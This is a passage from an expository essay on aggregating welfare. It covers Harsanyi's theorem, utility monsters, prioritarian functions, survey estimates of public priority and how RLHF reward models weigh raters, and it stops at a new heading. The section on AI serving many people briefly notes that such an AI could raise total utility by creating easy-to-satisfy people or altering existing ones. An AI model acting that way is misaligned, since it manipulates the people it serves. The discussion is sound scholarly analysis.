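Harsanyi's second argument does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. He said it rested on "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions". They are:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does society's ranking of gambles, which in the care example is the ranking the program uses.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, society ranks it higher.

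The last premise is the Pareto principle applied to gambles, before anyone knows how they turn out. Given these premises, Harsanyi proved that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where every weight a is positive and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof for two people, illustrated here with hours of care. Suppose Ana and Chloe can each get anything from 0 to 6 hours. Let each person's utility be 0 for no care and 1 for 6 hours, and let society's value be 0 when neither gets care and 1 when both get 6 hours. Let w be society's value when Ana gets 6 hours and Chloe none, and let v be its value when Chloe gets 6 hours and Ana none.

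Suppose Ana's utility for x hours is p, meaning she finds x hours just as good as a gamble that gives her 6 hours with probability p and none otherwise. If Chloe gets no care in either case, both of them are indifferent between the two, so society must be as well. Society's value for giving Ana x hours and Chloe none is therefore pw. By the same reasoning, if Chloe's utility for y hours is q, society's value for giving her y hours and Ana none is qv.

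Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana x hours and Chloe y, and tails gives neither of them anything. In the other, heads gives Ana x hours and Chloe none, and tails gives Chloe y hours and Ana none. Ana has a half chance of x hours either way, and Chloe a half chance of y, so both are indifferent. If S is society's value for giving Ana x hours and Chloe y together, then

½S + ½ × 0 = ½pw + ½qv

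and so S = pw + qv, a weighted sum of their utilities.

The adding comes from the arithmetic of probability. The comparison of the coin tosses is the moral step. Under the Pareto principle, society must not care whether Ana and Chloe win together or one wins at the other's expense.

### Where the weights come from

The proof leaves w and v unspecified. Under the zero-one rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe all have the function √(h/12). Weights of 1, 1 and 2 produce the split of 2, 2 and 8 hours. Equal weights produce 4, 4 and 4, and weights of 10, 1 and 2 produce 11.4, 0.1 and 0.5. All three sets of weights satisfy every premise of the theorem. Ben gets about seven minutes under the last set, but he can't use the theorem to object, because a program that gives his welfare very little weight is as consistent as one that weights everyone equally.

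Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility function so that all the weights come out equal. We can always do this, since a weight of 2 on √h is the same as a weight of 1 on 2√h. But this only moves the comparison between people from the weights into the functions, and Mongin and Pivato note that no assumption of the theorem justifies that choice of functions. They prefer Harsanyi's earlier view that each observer has their own weighting of individuals.

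Adding an explicit premise of impartiality removes arbitrary weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk propose that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose Ana is at level 3 and Chloe at level 5. Swapping their levels must leave total utility unchanged, and this can hold for every pair of levels only if the same function converts welfare to utility for both, apart from an added constant. But to apply the premise, the agency must already be able to compare Ana's welfare with Chloe's to know when they are at the same level.

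Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem itself involves comparisons. Broome held that it assumes they are possible. As Nebel explains Broome's view, the theorem also shows how to make them, because when we judge that a benefit to Chloe counts for more than a benefit to Ana, we are judging that Chloe's benefit is greater. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem neither assumes comparisons nor implies them. Broome's view is useful for inspecting a finished program, because the program's weights show how it compares people's gains. It is less useful for building one, because the designer wants to know whose benefit is greater before choosing the weights.

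Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that if a planner maximizes a weighted sum, an observer can't tell from her choices which part of Chloe's 2 is a weight and which part is utility. The observer can tell if she instead maximizes a mixture of the sum and the utility of the worst-off person. Her trade-offs then change when someone else becomes the worst off, and at that point she considers the two people equally well off.

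### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Ana is indifferent between 3 hours for certain and a coin toss between 12 hours and none. This might be because 3 hours does her half as much good as 12, or because she dislikes risk, even though every hour does her the same amount of good.

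The two explanations lead to different moral theories. If every hour does the same good, Ana's utility is the square root of her welfare, and a program that adds up such utilities applies a prioritarian function. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Weymark added that even writing society's ranking as a sum is a choice of notation. Cubing Ana's utilities preserves her ranking of every gamble, though a gamble's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. If we cube everyone's numbers, society's ranking stays the same but no longer follows their sum.

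Harsanyi was not persuaded, and accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation" in an exchange that Greaves reproduces in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. He argued that if Sen accepted the premises, Sen would have to choose policies by adding up these utilities, and that refusing to call them welfare would only hide his utilitarianism. This doesn't answer Sen, who could accept the policy and still deny that it maximizes total welfare.

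Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a better reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a utilitarian who has an independent measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. They assume only that this measure puts outcomes in the same order as each person's preferences. They then suppose that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Riskless outcomes are now ranked both by the sum of welfare and by a weighted sum of gambling utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their gambling utility. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare, although the weights may still be unequal.

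Extending the Pareto principle to gambles can bring it into conflict with a utilitarian's measure of welfare. Suppose a utilitarian believes that every hour does the same good, and must choose between giving everyone 5 hours for certain and tossing a coin that gives everyone either 12 hours or none. The coin toss has the higher expected total, but Ana, Ben and Chloe would all prefer the 5 hours. The utilitarian could become more cautious and choose the 5 hours too, but Fleurbaey and Mongin's result implies that no attitude to risk will avoid every conflict of this kind. The utilitarian has to change the measure of welfare or give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Someone who thinks people are too cautious for their own good might reasonably give up the Pareto principle for gambles.

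Greaves thinks the dispute is about words. Calling one cube "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She argues that before decision theory, it was similarly indeterminate what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice another. Harsanyi chose one meaning and then showed that, given his premises, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true in that sense. Greaves may be right that the dispute is about words, but a care agency still has to choose a scale, and squaring the three original functions is enough to give Chloe every hour.

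Harsanyi's theorem is informative even if the dispute over it isn't settled. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if we accept its premises and impartiality, the right attitude to inequality between people must match the right attitude to risk within one life. If a certain 5 units of welfare is better for Ana than a coin toss between 10 and none, then giving Ana and Ben 5 each is better than giving one of them 10 and the other none. To conclude that we should simply add up welfare, a defender of Harsanyi must argue that the certain 5 and the coin toss are equally good for Ana, which many people would find hard to believe.

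### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society's ranking should satisfy expected utility theory. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates his point with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than to give the kidney directly to one of them. But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, the theory's independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one patient outright.

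Broome replied that the description of the outcomes leaves out fairness. Getting a kidney after a fair lottery is different from getting it because an official picked your name, and losing a fair lottery is different from never having had a chance. If fairness is part of the outcome, preferring the coin toss breaks no axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the descriptions matter but say that no one has yet shown how to rewrite them without contradiction. Rewriting them could also make the axiom empty, since almost any choice becomes consistent if the history of an outcome can always count as part of it.

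Bradley and Stefánsson explore another answer, that a chance can be valuable in itself. If the kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, a coin toss has a total value of 1.2, so a utilitarian can prefer it to simply giving the kidney to one of them. This requires giving up expected utility theory for individuals as well. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives to that theory support the coin toss only under rather specific assumptions, and that a theory which treats chances as goods does better.

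When two patients would benefit equally from a kidney, a program that maximizes the sum of utilities can toss a coin, because the expected total is the same either way. But if the first patient would gain 1.05 and the second 1, the program will always give the kidney to the first. A coin toss would lower the expected total from 1.05 to 1.025, and someone who cares about fair chances might accept that loss.

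### How welfare is spread

The more familiar complaint is that the sum doesn't reflect how utility is distributed. Two people with utilities of 5 and 5 have the same total as two with 10 and 0. The split of 2, 2 and 8 hours gives Ana and Ben utilities of 1.4 each and Chloe 5.7, although Chloe would already be better off than them with equal shares.

Utilitarians usually reply that diminishing returns favor equality, because an extra hour does more for someone who has few hours. This is true of people with similar utility functions, and it is why Ana and Ben get the same number of hours. But diminishing returns don't justify an equal share for people who get less out of each hour than others do.

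The aggregation theorem gives another reply. Suppose a planner values equal outcomes for their own sake. She compares a coin toss that gives either Ana or Ben 6 hours and the other none with a gamble that has a 49 percent chance of giving both of them 6 hours and a 51 percent chance of giving both none. Ana and Ben each prefer the coin toss because it gives them a 50 percent chance of getting the hours. But it always leaves one of them worse off than the other, so the planner may choose the gamble even though both prefer the coin toss.

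That is uncomfortable, but the planner can defend it. Ana and Ben agree only because neither knows who will lose. The planner knows that one of them will, and once the coin has landed, the loser would have no reason to prefer the unequal result. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of welfare is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. A planner can keep the principle for outcomes that are certain and still give extra weight to the worse off, as the prioritarian functions in the next section do.

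People can also agree because they hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the agency to switch to a new provider. Ana needs help in the morning and expects the provider to favor people who need morning help, while Ben needs help in the evening and expects it to favor people who need evening help. Mongin and Pivato set out a theorem showing that Harsanyi's argument fails in such cases. If two people have different utilities and assign different probabilities to events, but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, no social ranking can satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. The agency could use one set of probabilities for everyone, but it would then sometimes reject a policy that everyone wants.

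### What an AI serving many people should maximize

The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay assumes that the AI and every person satisfy expected utility theory and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. It concludes that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule could lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone. It rejects a separate term for equality, arguing that people's utilities already reflect their aversion to risk.

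Readers disputed this in the essay's comments. One pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. An AI serving a changing population could raise total utility by creating people who are easy to satisfy or by altering existing people. The essay now states this assumption.

Another reader asked what would happen if the AI also had to leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Suppose one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips, another wants it turned into staples, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. An AI that made either result certain would reduce the other agent's chance from 30 percent to zero. A coin toss gives each agent a 50 percent chance, so the AI has to prefer it to either certain result, which expected utility theory does not allow. Diamond's case raises the same problem, but with fairness rather than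 bargaining power as the reason for the coin toss. Someone suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI that maximizes the winner's goal. The reader who raised the problem replied that such an AI would not itself embody the two agents' agreement.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the project more broadly. They deny that a rational agent, human or artificial, must satisfy expected utility theory, so they would not accept the essay's starting point. They also argue that the preferences people report may not track their welfare, and that a system that maximizes the aggregate gives people reasons to misreport. They want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. For a care program, this seems a better way to decide who sets the weights. But the people negotiating would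 still have to agree on whether Chloe's hour counts for more than Ben's, unless they chose a rule that doesn't require that comparison.

The discussion of the essay also covered utility monsters, beings that get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum gives them nearly everything. One reply was that the designer can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number. The theorem permits any positive weight, but it gives no reason to choose a particular one. A designer who shrinks the weight because the split looks wrong is relying on a view about fair shares that does not come from adding up utilities.

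## Utility monsters and priority for the worse off

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. It is a being that gains more from any sacrifice than the people who make the sacrifice lose. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick utility monsters and experience machines* (2019) reprints the passage, in which Nozick complains that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". His argument has four premises:

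1. There could be a being that always gains more from a resource than anyone else loses by giving it up.
2. If such a being existed, total utility would be highest when it had everything.
3. According to utilitarianism, we should bring about the highest total.
4. It would be wrong to give the being everything.

If all four claims are true, utilitarianism is false. The second follows from the description of the monster and the third is what utilitarians believe, so a utilitarian has to reject the first or the fourth. Maximizing average utility instead doesn't help, because it gives the same result when the group's size is fixed. If the group can shrink, Nozick adds, maximizing the average would permit someone to kill everyone else if this made him ecstatic.

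Chloe becomes close to a utility monster if we raise her factor in the care example from 2 to 10, so that h hours give her a utility of 10√h. Maximizing total utility then gives her 11.8 of the 12 hours and leaves Ana and Ben seven minutes each. They get those minutes only because Chloe has diminishing returns. Barta (2021) points out in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* that a monster takes everything only if its utility keeps rising at a high, constant rate.

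Someone whose utility rises at even a modest constant rate can end up with most of the hours. Suppose every hour adds 0.5 to Chloe's utility, however many she already has. Ana's first hour adds 1 to hers, but after that, additional care adds less to Ana's utility than to Chloe's. Maximizing the sum therefore gives Ana and Ben one hour each and Chloe the other 10. If the agency had 100 hours, Chloe would get 98.

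### Where a factor of 10 could come from

A program could multiply Chloe's square root by 10 even if she is not a utility monster. The 10 may be an accident of the scale, like the one that earlier changed Ana's function without changing anything about Ana. If all three people really have a utility of √h, the split that favors Chloe produces a total of 4.1, while equal shares would produce 6. Fixing this error takes a better scale, through normalisation or some other method, and raises no question of moral principle.

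Chloe may also have exaggerated. If her true factor is 2 and she reports 10, she gets 11.8 hours instead of 8. Total true utility then falls from 8.5 to 7.5, below the 8 that equal shares would produce. A program that maximizes reported welfare can therefore produce less welfare than one that collects no reports. The agency could check reports against evidence, or use a rule under which no one gains by lying.

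The case tests utilitarianism only if the tenfold difference is real. If it is, the utilitarian split raises Chloe's utility from 20 under equal shares to 34 and lowers Ana's and Ben's from 2 to 0.3 each. Because the program has measured everyone's welfare correctly, Ana and Ben can object only to how it uses the measurements.

### Sen's disability case

An objection to maximizing total utility can also be made using ordinary people. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else, whom he calls a "pleasure-wizard". Maximizing total utility means giving the pleasure-wizard more money. If utility rises with the square root of income, for example, the pleasure-wizard gets £800 of every £1,000 and the disabled person gets £200. The disabled person would be worse off even with an equal income, and maximizing total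 utility gives them less than that.

Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off overall and also gain less from an extra pound. He did not claim that disabled people in general gain less from money. Someone who needs a wheelchair may gain more from the next £500 than anyone else would, and the sum would then favor that person. The objection holds even if the worse off need not always come first, as long as being worse off counts for something, because the sum includes only gains and losses.

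A utilitarian could avoid the result by assigning the disabled person a higher utility for each pound. Sen replies that the number would then reflect the moral importance of the person's income rather than how much the person gains from it. Likewise, if staff at a care agency raise a client's factor because the split looks unfair, nobody can later use that factor as evidence of how much care helps the client.

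### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians reject the fourth premise. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines a monster that begins in terrible agony. Any unowned resource that could spare a human a week of mild suffering could instead spare the monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks it is very plausibly right to give the monster all of these resources. If so, it is not absurd in general for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

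He admits that the case is harder if people must give up what they already have, and perhaps die, to relieve the monster. He still finds the utilitarian answer defensible and suspects that those who reject it are favoring whoever happens to hold the resources.

The care example shows why the two monsters seem so different. Suppose we subtract 30 from Chloe's utility, so that with equal shares she is at −10 instead of 20. Maximizing the sum still gives her 11.8 hours, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which split has the highest total. But those hours now lift her from deep misery to about 4, and the split is much easier to defend. Every gain and loss is the same as before, so if our judgment has changed, we must care about how well off people are as well as how much they gain.

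Chappell similarly suggests, as one possible explanation, that Nozick's case troubles us because the monster is already doing well. If so, the case appeals to the familiar view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He thinks this should comfort utilitarians, who already have answers to that view. But Ana and Ben would still have seven minutes of care each, and many people share their complaint.

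### Denying that monsters are possible

Derek Parfit questioned the first premise. In a passage that Barta quotes, he argued that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know for everyone's sacrifice to be worthwhile. He thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to it much. Stroppa replies in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that it is unclear why the laws of nature would limit how good a life can be. He adds that we don't need to imagine the monster's life in detail to judge that no amount of welfare for one being would make everyone's sacrifice worthwhile.

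Parfit's reply also helps an allocator little, because a factor of 10 is enough to leave Ana and Ben with minutes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that much larger factors may become possible. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways digital minds could qualify. A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or create preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

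Other routes depend on how many minds the same resources can support. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. None of those minds would need a life better than ours, so Parfit's doubt about what we can imagine would not apply. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and readers who doubt this can reject the whole argument. But their list of routes covers pleasure, preferences and achievements such as knowledge and friendship, so changing one's theory of welfare is unlikely to be enough to avoid the conclusion.

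Non-utilitarians face the problem too. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do. If digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tries to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day keeps a digital mind alive for a year. Avoiding both results would require favoring humans or restricting how fast digital minds can reproduce.

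Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Measured by total welfare, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. The compromise depends on that added wealth. If a system has only 12 hours of care to allocate, a 0.01 percent share is about four seconds.

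### Capping utilities

A designer could instead put a ceiling on the utility each person can contribute to the total. With a ceiling of 10, Chloe reaches it after one hour, and Ana and Ben get 5.5 hours each. With a ceiling of 20 everyone gets 4 hours, and with a ceiling of 30 Chloe gets 9. The split therefore depends on the ceiling, and the example gives no basis for choosing one. A ceiling also excludes further gains from the total, so if Ana and Ben went on holiday, giving Chloe their unused hours would not raise it.

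Stroppa notes that economists often assume an upper limit on utility because it avoids some paradoxes about gambles with unlimited prizes. Whether welfare itself has a limit is a separate question, and he is unconvinced by the arguments for a limit.

Normalising everyone's utility to the same range would give each person 4 hours, but only by erasing a difference we have assumed is real. Shulman and Bostrom add that methods meant to weight every set of preferences equally might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Such methods also leave out the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something.

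### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit (1997) discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, who thought it more urgent to help the worse off of two children even though the other would gain more. The square-root function used earlier belongs to a common family of prioritarian functions, in which the program maximizes the sum, over all people, of

u^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where u is a person's utility and γ sets the strength of the priority. A small gain to someone at utility u counts in proportion to u^(−γ). At γ = 0 this is the ordinary sum. At γ = 0.5, a small gain to someone at 4 counts half as much as the same gain to someone at 1, and at γ = 2 it counts a sixteenth as much. At γ = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of u takes its place, which gives Nash welfare. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

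If a person's utility is k√h, a little more care raises their term at a rate proportional to k^(1−γ) × h^(−(1+γ)/2). The best split makes these rates equal, so hours are proportional to

k^(2(1−γ)/(1+γ))

The table shows Chloe's share of the 12 hours when her factor is 10 and when it is 0.1. Ana and Ben each have a factor of 1 and split the rest equally.

| Strength of priority | Chloe's hours if her factor is 10 | Chloe's hours if her factor is 0.1 |
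|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (utilitarian sum) | 11.8 | 0.06 |
| γ = 0.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| γ = 1 (Nash welfare) | 4 | 4 |
| γ = 2 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Maximin | 0.06 | 11.8 |

Giving priority to the worse off deals with the utility monster but creates the opposite problem. When Chloe benefits very little from care, maximin gives her nearly all of it. Compared with equal shares, this raises her utility from 0.2 to 0.34 and lowers Ana's and Ben's from 2 to 0.34 each. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with the name "Priority Monster" for a being so badly off that the slightest relief to it would justify great harm to everyone else.

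Sen makes the same complaint about leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Leximin prefers utilities of 3 and 2 to utilities of 4 and 1, and still prefers them to 10 and 1. It also puts the worst-off person ahead of any number of others, even a billion. Sen reports a proof that leximin can't be limited to choices that affect exactly two people. If a rule must handle every possible set of utilities, and rank any two outcomes using only the utilities in those outcomes, then a rule that follows leximin in two-person conflicts must follow it in all choices.

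Setting γ to 1 avoids both extremes, but only because Chloe's factor doesn't affect the allocation under Nash welfare. Values between 0 and 1 give more to people who gain more, so a large enough factor still makes Chloe a utility monster. At γ = 0.5, a factor of 1,000 gives her 11.8 hours again.

Stroppa's solution is to let each increase in a person's welfare add some moral value, but to put a fixed limit on the total that person can contribute. Functions with γ above 1 have such a limit. At γ = 2, for instance, each person contributes −1/u, which approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. Raising Ana from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and no gain to someone already at 2 can add as much, however large it is. Stroppa accepts this absolute form of priority in order to avoid the utility monster.

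Priority for the worse off doesn't protect Ana's and Ben's shares when the program serves many more people. If it had to serve 998 copies of Chloe alongside Ana and Ben, each copy with a factor of 1, every rule in the table would give each person 43 seconds. Priority also doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. People gain by exaggerating how much care helps them when γ is below 1, and by understating it when γ is above 1.

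Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues that benefits to the worse off count for no more than equal benefits to others. He derives this from roughly these three premises: one outcome is better than another if it is better for every individual; one outcome is better than another if it has higher total utility, higher average utility and no more inequality; and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who sets γ above zero must reject at least one of these premises.

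Giving priority to the worse off also can't correct a poor measure of welfare. Sen changes his example so that the disabled person is cheerful by temperament and as happy as everyone else. Leximin applied to happiness then gives no extra help with the disability. Rawls applies maximin to goods such as income and liberties instead of utility, but this gives the disabled person nothing extra either, because two people with the same income count as equally well off in that respect. Sen concludes that neither utility nor such goods fully capture what people need.

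### How much priority the public wants

Philosophical argument doesn't determine a value for γ, but a public agency might reasonably ask what the public thinks. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 to 10 and saw how the UK population answers that question. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how important it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from various starting levels, with the importance of a rise from 2 to 3 fixed at 100.

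The median answer was 83 for a move from 3 to 4, 72 for 5 to 6, 60 for 7 to 8 and 49 for 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina summarize the answers with the prioritarian formula above and estimate a γ of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction. Weighting gains this way can change which policy is best. Moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9 produces more total satisfaction than moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3, but with the median weights, the second policy is worth 100,000 and the first only 75,000.

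Many respondents struggled with the task. Twenty-one percent said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers imply a γ of −0.10, or roughly no priority. Among the 27 percent who said the questions made complete sense, γ was 0.61. Layard and Oparina infer that 0.48 may understate how much priority people want. But the answer scale stopped at 100, so nobody could rate any improvement as more important than the move from 2 to 3, which may have pushed answers towards priority.

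Views also varied between groups. The estimate was 0.55 for people aged 18 to 34 and 0.36 for those over 54. It was about 0.5 for most people who rated their own lives at 7 or below, but 0.14 for those who rated them 10. An agency that adopts the median is therefore choosing a compromise between people who disagree.

Layard and Oparina compare their results with very different ones from a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, which asked 300 UK adults to choose between guaranteed levels of life satisfaction and gambles. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles. The gamble figures correspond to a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. When Chloe's factor is 10, she would get 8.6 hours using the survey's γ and between half an hour and 1.4 hours using the gambles'. Gambles may partly measure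 people's caution about their own lives, so the survey's direct questions seem closer to what an allocator needs. But neither method is precise enough to settle Chloe's share.

The estimate also depends on where the scale begins. If the life satisfaction scale ran from 10 to 20, the same median answers would imply a γ of about 1.5. So a care program where zero means "no care" can't simply use a γ from a survey where zero means "not at all satisfied".

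### Priority in an emergency

How much priority the worse off should get may depend on how bad things are overall. Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a crisis many guidelines favor those most likely to survive. The primary goal of New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, was to save the most lives in a flu pandemic. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models a rule that moves towards the utilitarian sum as overall welfare falls and towards maximin as it rises.

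Switching between the two rules at a fixed threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 30 and 60 percent. The ventilator would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5. The hospital maximizes the average chance in a crisis, when overall welfare is below 0.5, and the lowest chance in normal times. If it assumes a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, but the average is then 0.6, too high for a crisis. If it assumes normal times, it helps the weaker patient, but the lowest chance is then 0.45, too low for normal times.

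Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to match the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, overall welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

so the lowest chance gets more weight when v is high. Helping the weaker patient gives a v of 0.49 and helping the stronger gives 0.46, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If both patients' initial chances were half as high, the figures would be 0.25 and 0.26, and the ventilator would go to the stronger patient.

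With many patients, the model gives ventilators to the most vulnerable if there are enough ventilators relative to the number of vulnerable patients, and to the strongest otherwise. This is partly because the model bases priority only on the lowest chance. When there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, someone remains at the lowest level whatever the hospital does, so the model gives no extra weight to helping some of them. A prioritarian function with a moderate γ would still give extra weight to each of those gains.

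The model describes how priority could vary consistently, but it doesn't show that priority should fall in a crisis. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite rule, under which priority rises, and note that governments have responded to crises by shifting education spending towards vulnerable students. A care agency whose budget has shrunk could cite either precedent. Home care seems closer to education, because a few hours of care can still help the frailest client, whereas a ventilator may not save the sickest patient.

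## How models trained on human ratings weigh one person against another

A developer who trains a language model on human ratings doesn't set a γ or a weight for each person, but the training method weighs people against each other anyway. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe its steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026):

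1. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The second step normally uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person picks A is

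1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent. A gap of 2 makes it 88 percent and a gap of 5 makes it 99.3 percent.

Each answer gets only one score even when raters' tastes differ, so the fitting procedure determines how much each rater's tastes count. If all raters had the same tastes, their occasional mistakes would average out and the scores would reflect what they all want.

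### How a strong minority loses

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A by 2 units of utility and 40 percent prefer B by 5. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities in place of the scores. Users in the majority pick A 88 percent of the time, and those in the minority pick it 0.7 percent. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 53 percent of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than B. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

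The third step can turn this small gap into near certainty that the model will write A. If the original model writes A and B equally often, light training towards high scores makes it write A 53 percent of the time. Training ten times as strong raises this to 78 percent, and training fifty times as strong raises it to 99.8 percent.

Even if the minority preferred B by 50 units, and so picked it every time instead of 99.3 percent of the time, A would still win 53 percent of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, find that if the differences between answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, RLHF in effect takes a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is higher for people who hesitate than for people who nearly always choose the same way, so the method discounts people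 with strong, consistent preferences. Past a certain point, caring more adds almost nothing to a person's influence.

### A unit made of hesitation

The example assumed that the majority's 2 units and the minority's 5 are on the same scale. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a person prefers one answer by 1 unit if they pick it 73 percent of the time. The size of the unit therefore depends on how random that person's choices are, but RLHF assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. This assumption resembles Edgeworth's proposal to count the smallest difference a person can notice as one unit of utility, and it has a similar weakness.

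People can be inconsistent because they care little or because they are tired, hurried or unsure. Suppose the 60 percent in the example were rushing, and with more time their choices would show a preference for A of 4 units instead of 2. A's average utility would then be higher than B's by 0.4. The raters' tastes are the same in both versions, so the claim that B is better by 0.8 depends on treating a hurried person's unit as equal to a careful person's.

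*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a related point about choices that split close to 50–50. Two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see, for example because the other has a subtle error in a long calculation. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both cases as small differences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a problem with near-unanimous choices. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are the same, the formula counts the two improvements as equally large.

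*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls reward learning from human ratings "a hidden social welfare function" and notes that it can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a rater who slightly prefers option A, and would pick it 62 percent of the time if answering honestly, has more influence if they pick it every time.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

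Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, provided there are enough comparisons and each answer can have any score. Halpern and colleagues identify this rule as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. It tends to favor answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

It also lets a third answer reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose raters also see an answer C, which the majority likes 2 units less than B and the minority likes 3 units less than B. B beats C 91 percent of the time, and A beats C 64 percent. If all three pairs are equally common, B wins 69 percent of its comparisons and A wins 58 percent. B now gets the higher score, although A still wins most direct comparisons with B.

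The change happens to favor the answer with the higher average utility, but a different C could have had the opposite effect. The developer changed only the list of answers, not anyone's view of A or B. Such lists often contain many paraphrases of the same reply. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of one answer can shift the scores of the others, and they describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others.

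A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it computes all the scores from the same parameters. As a result, its rankings can violate even Pareto efficiency. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the model may rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

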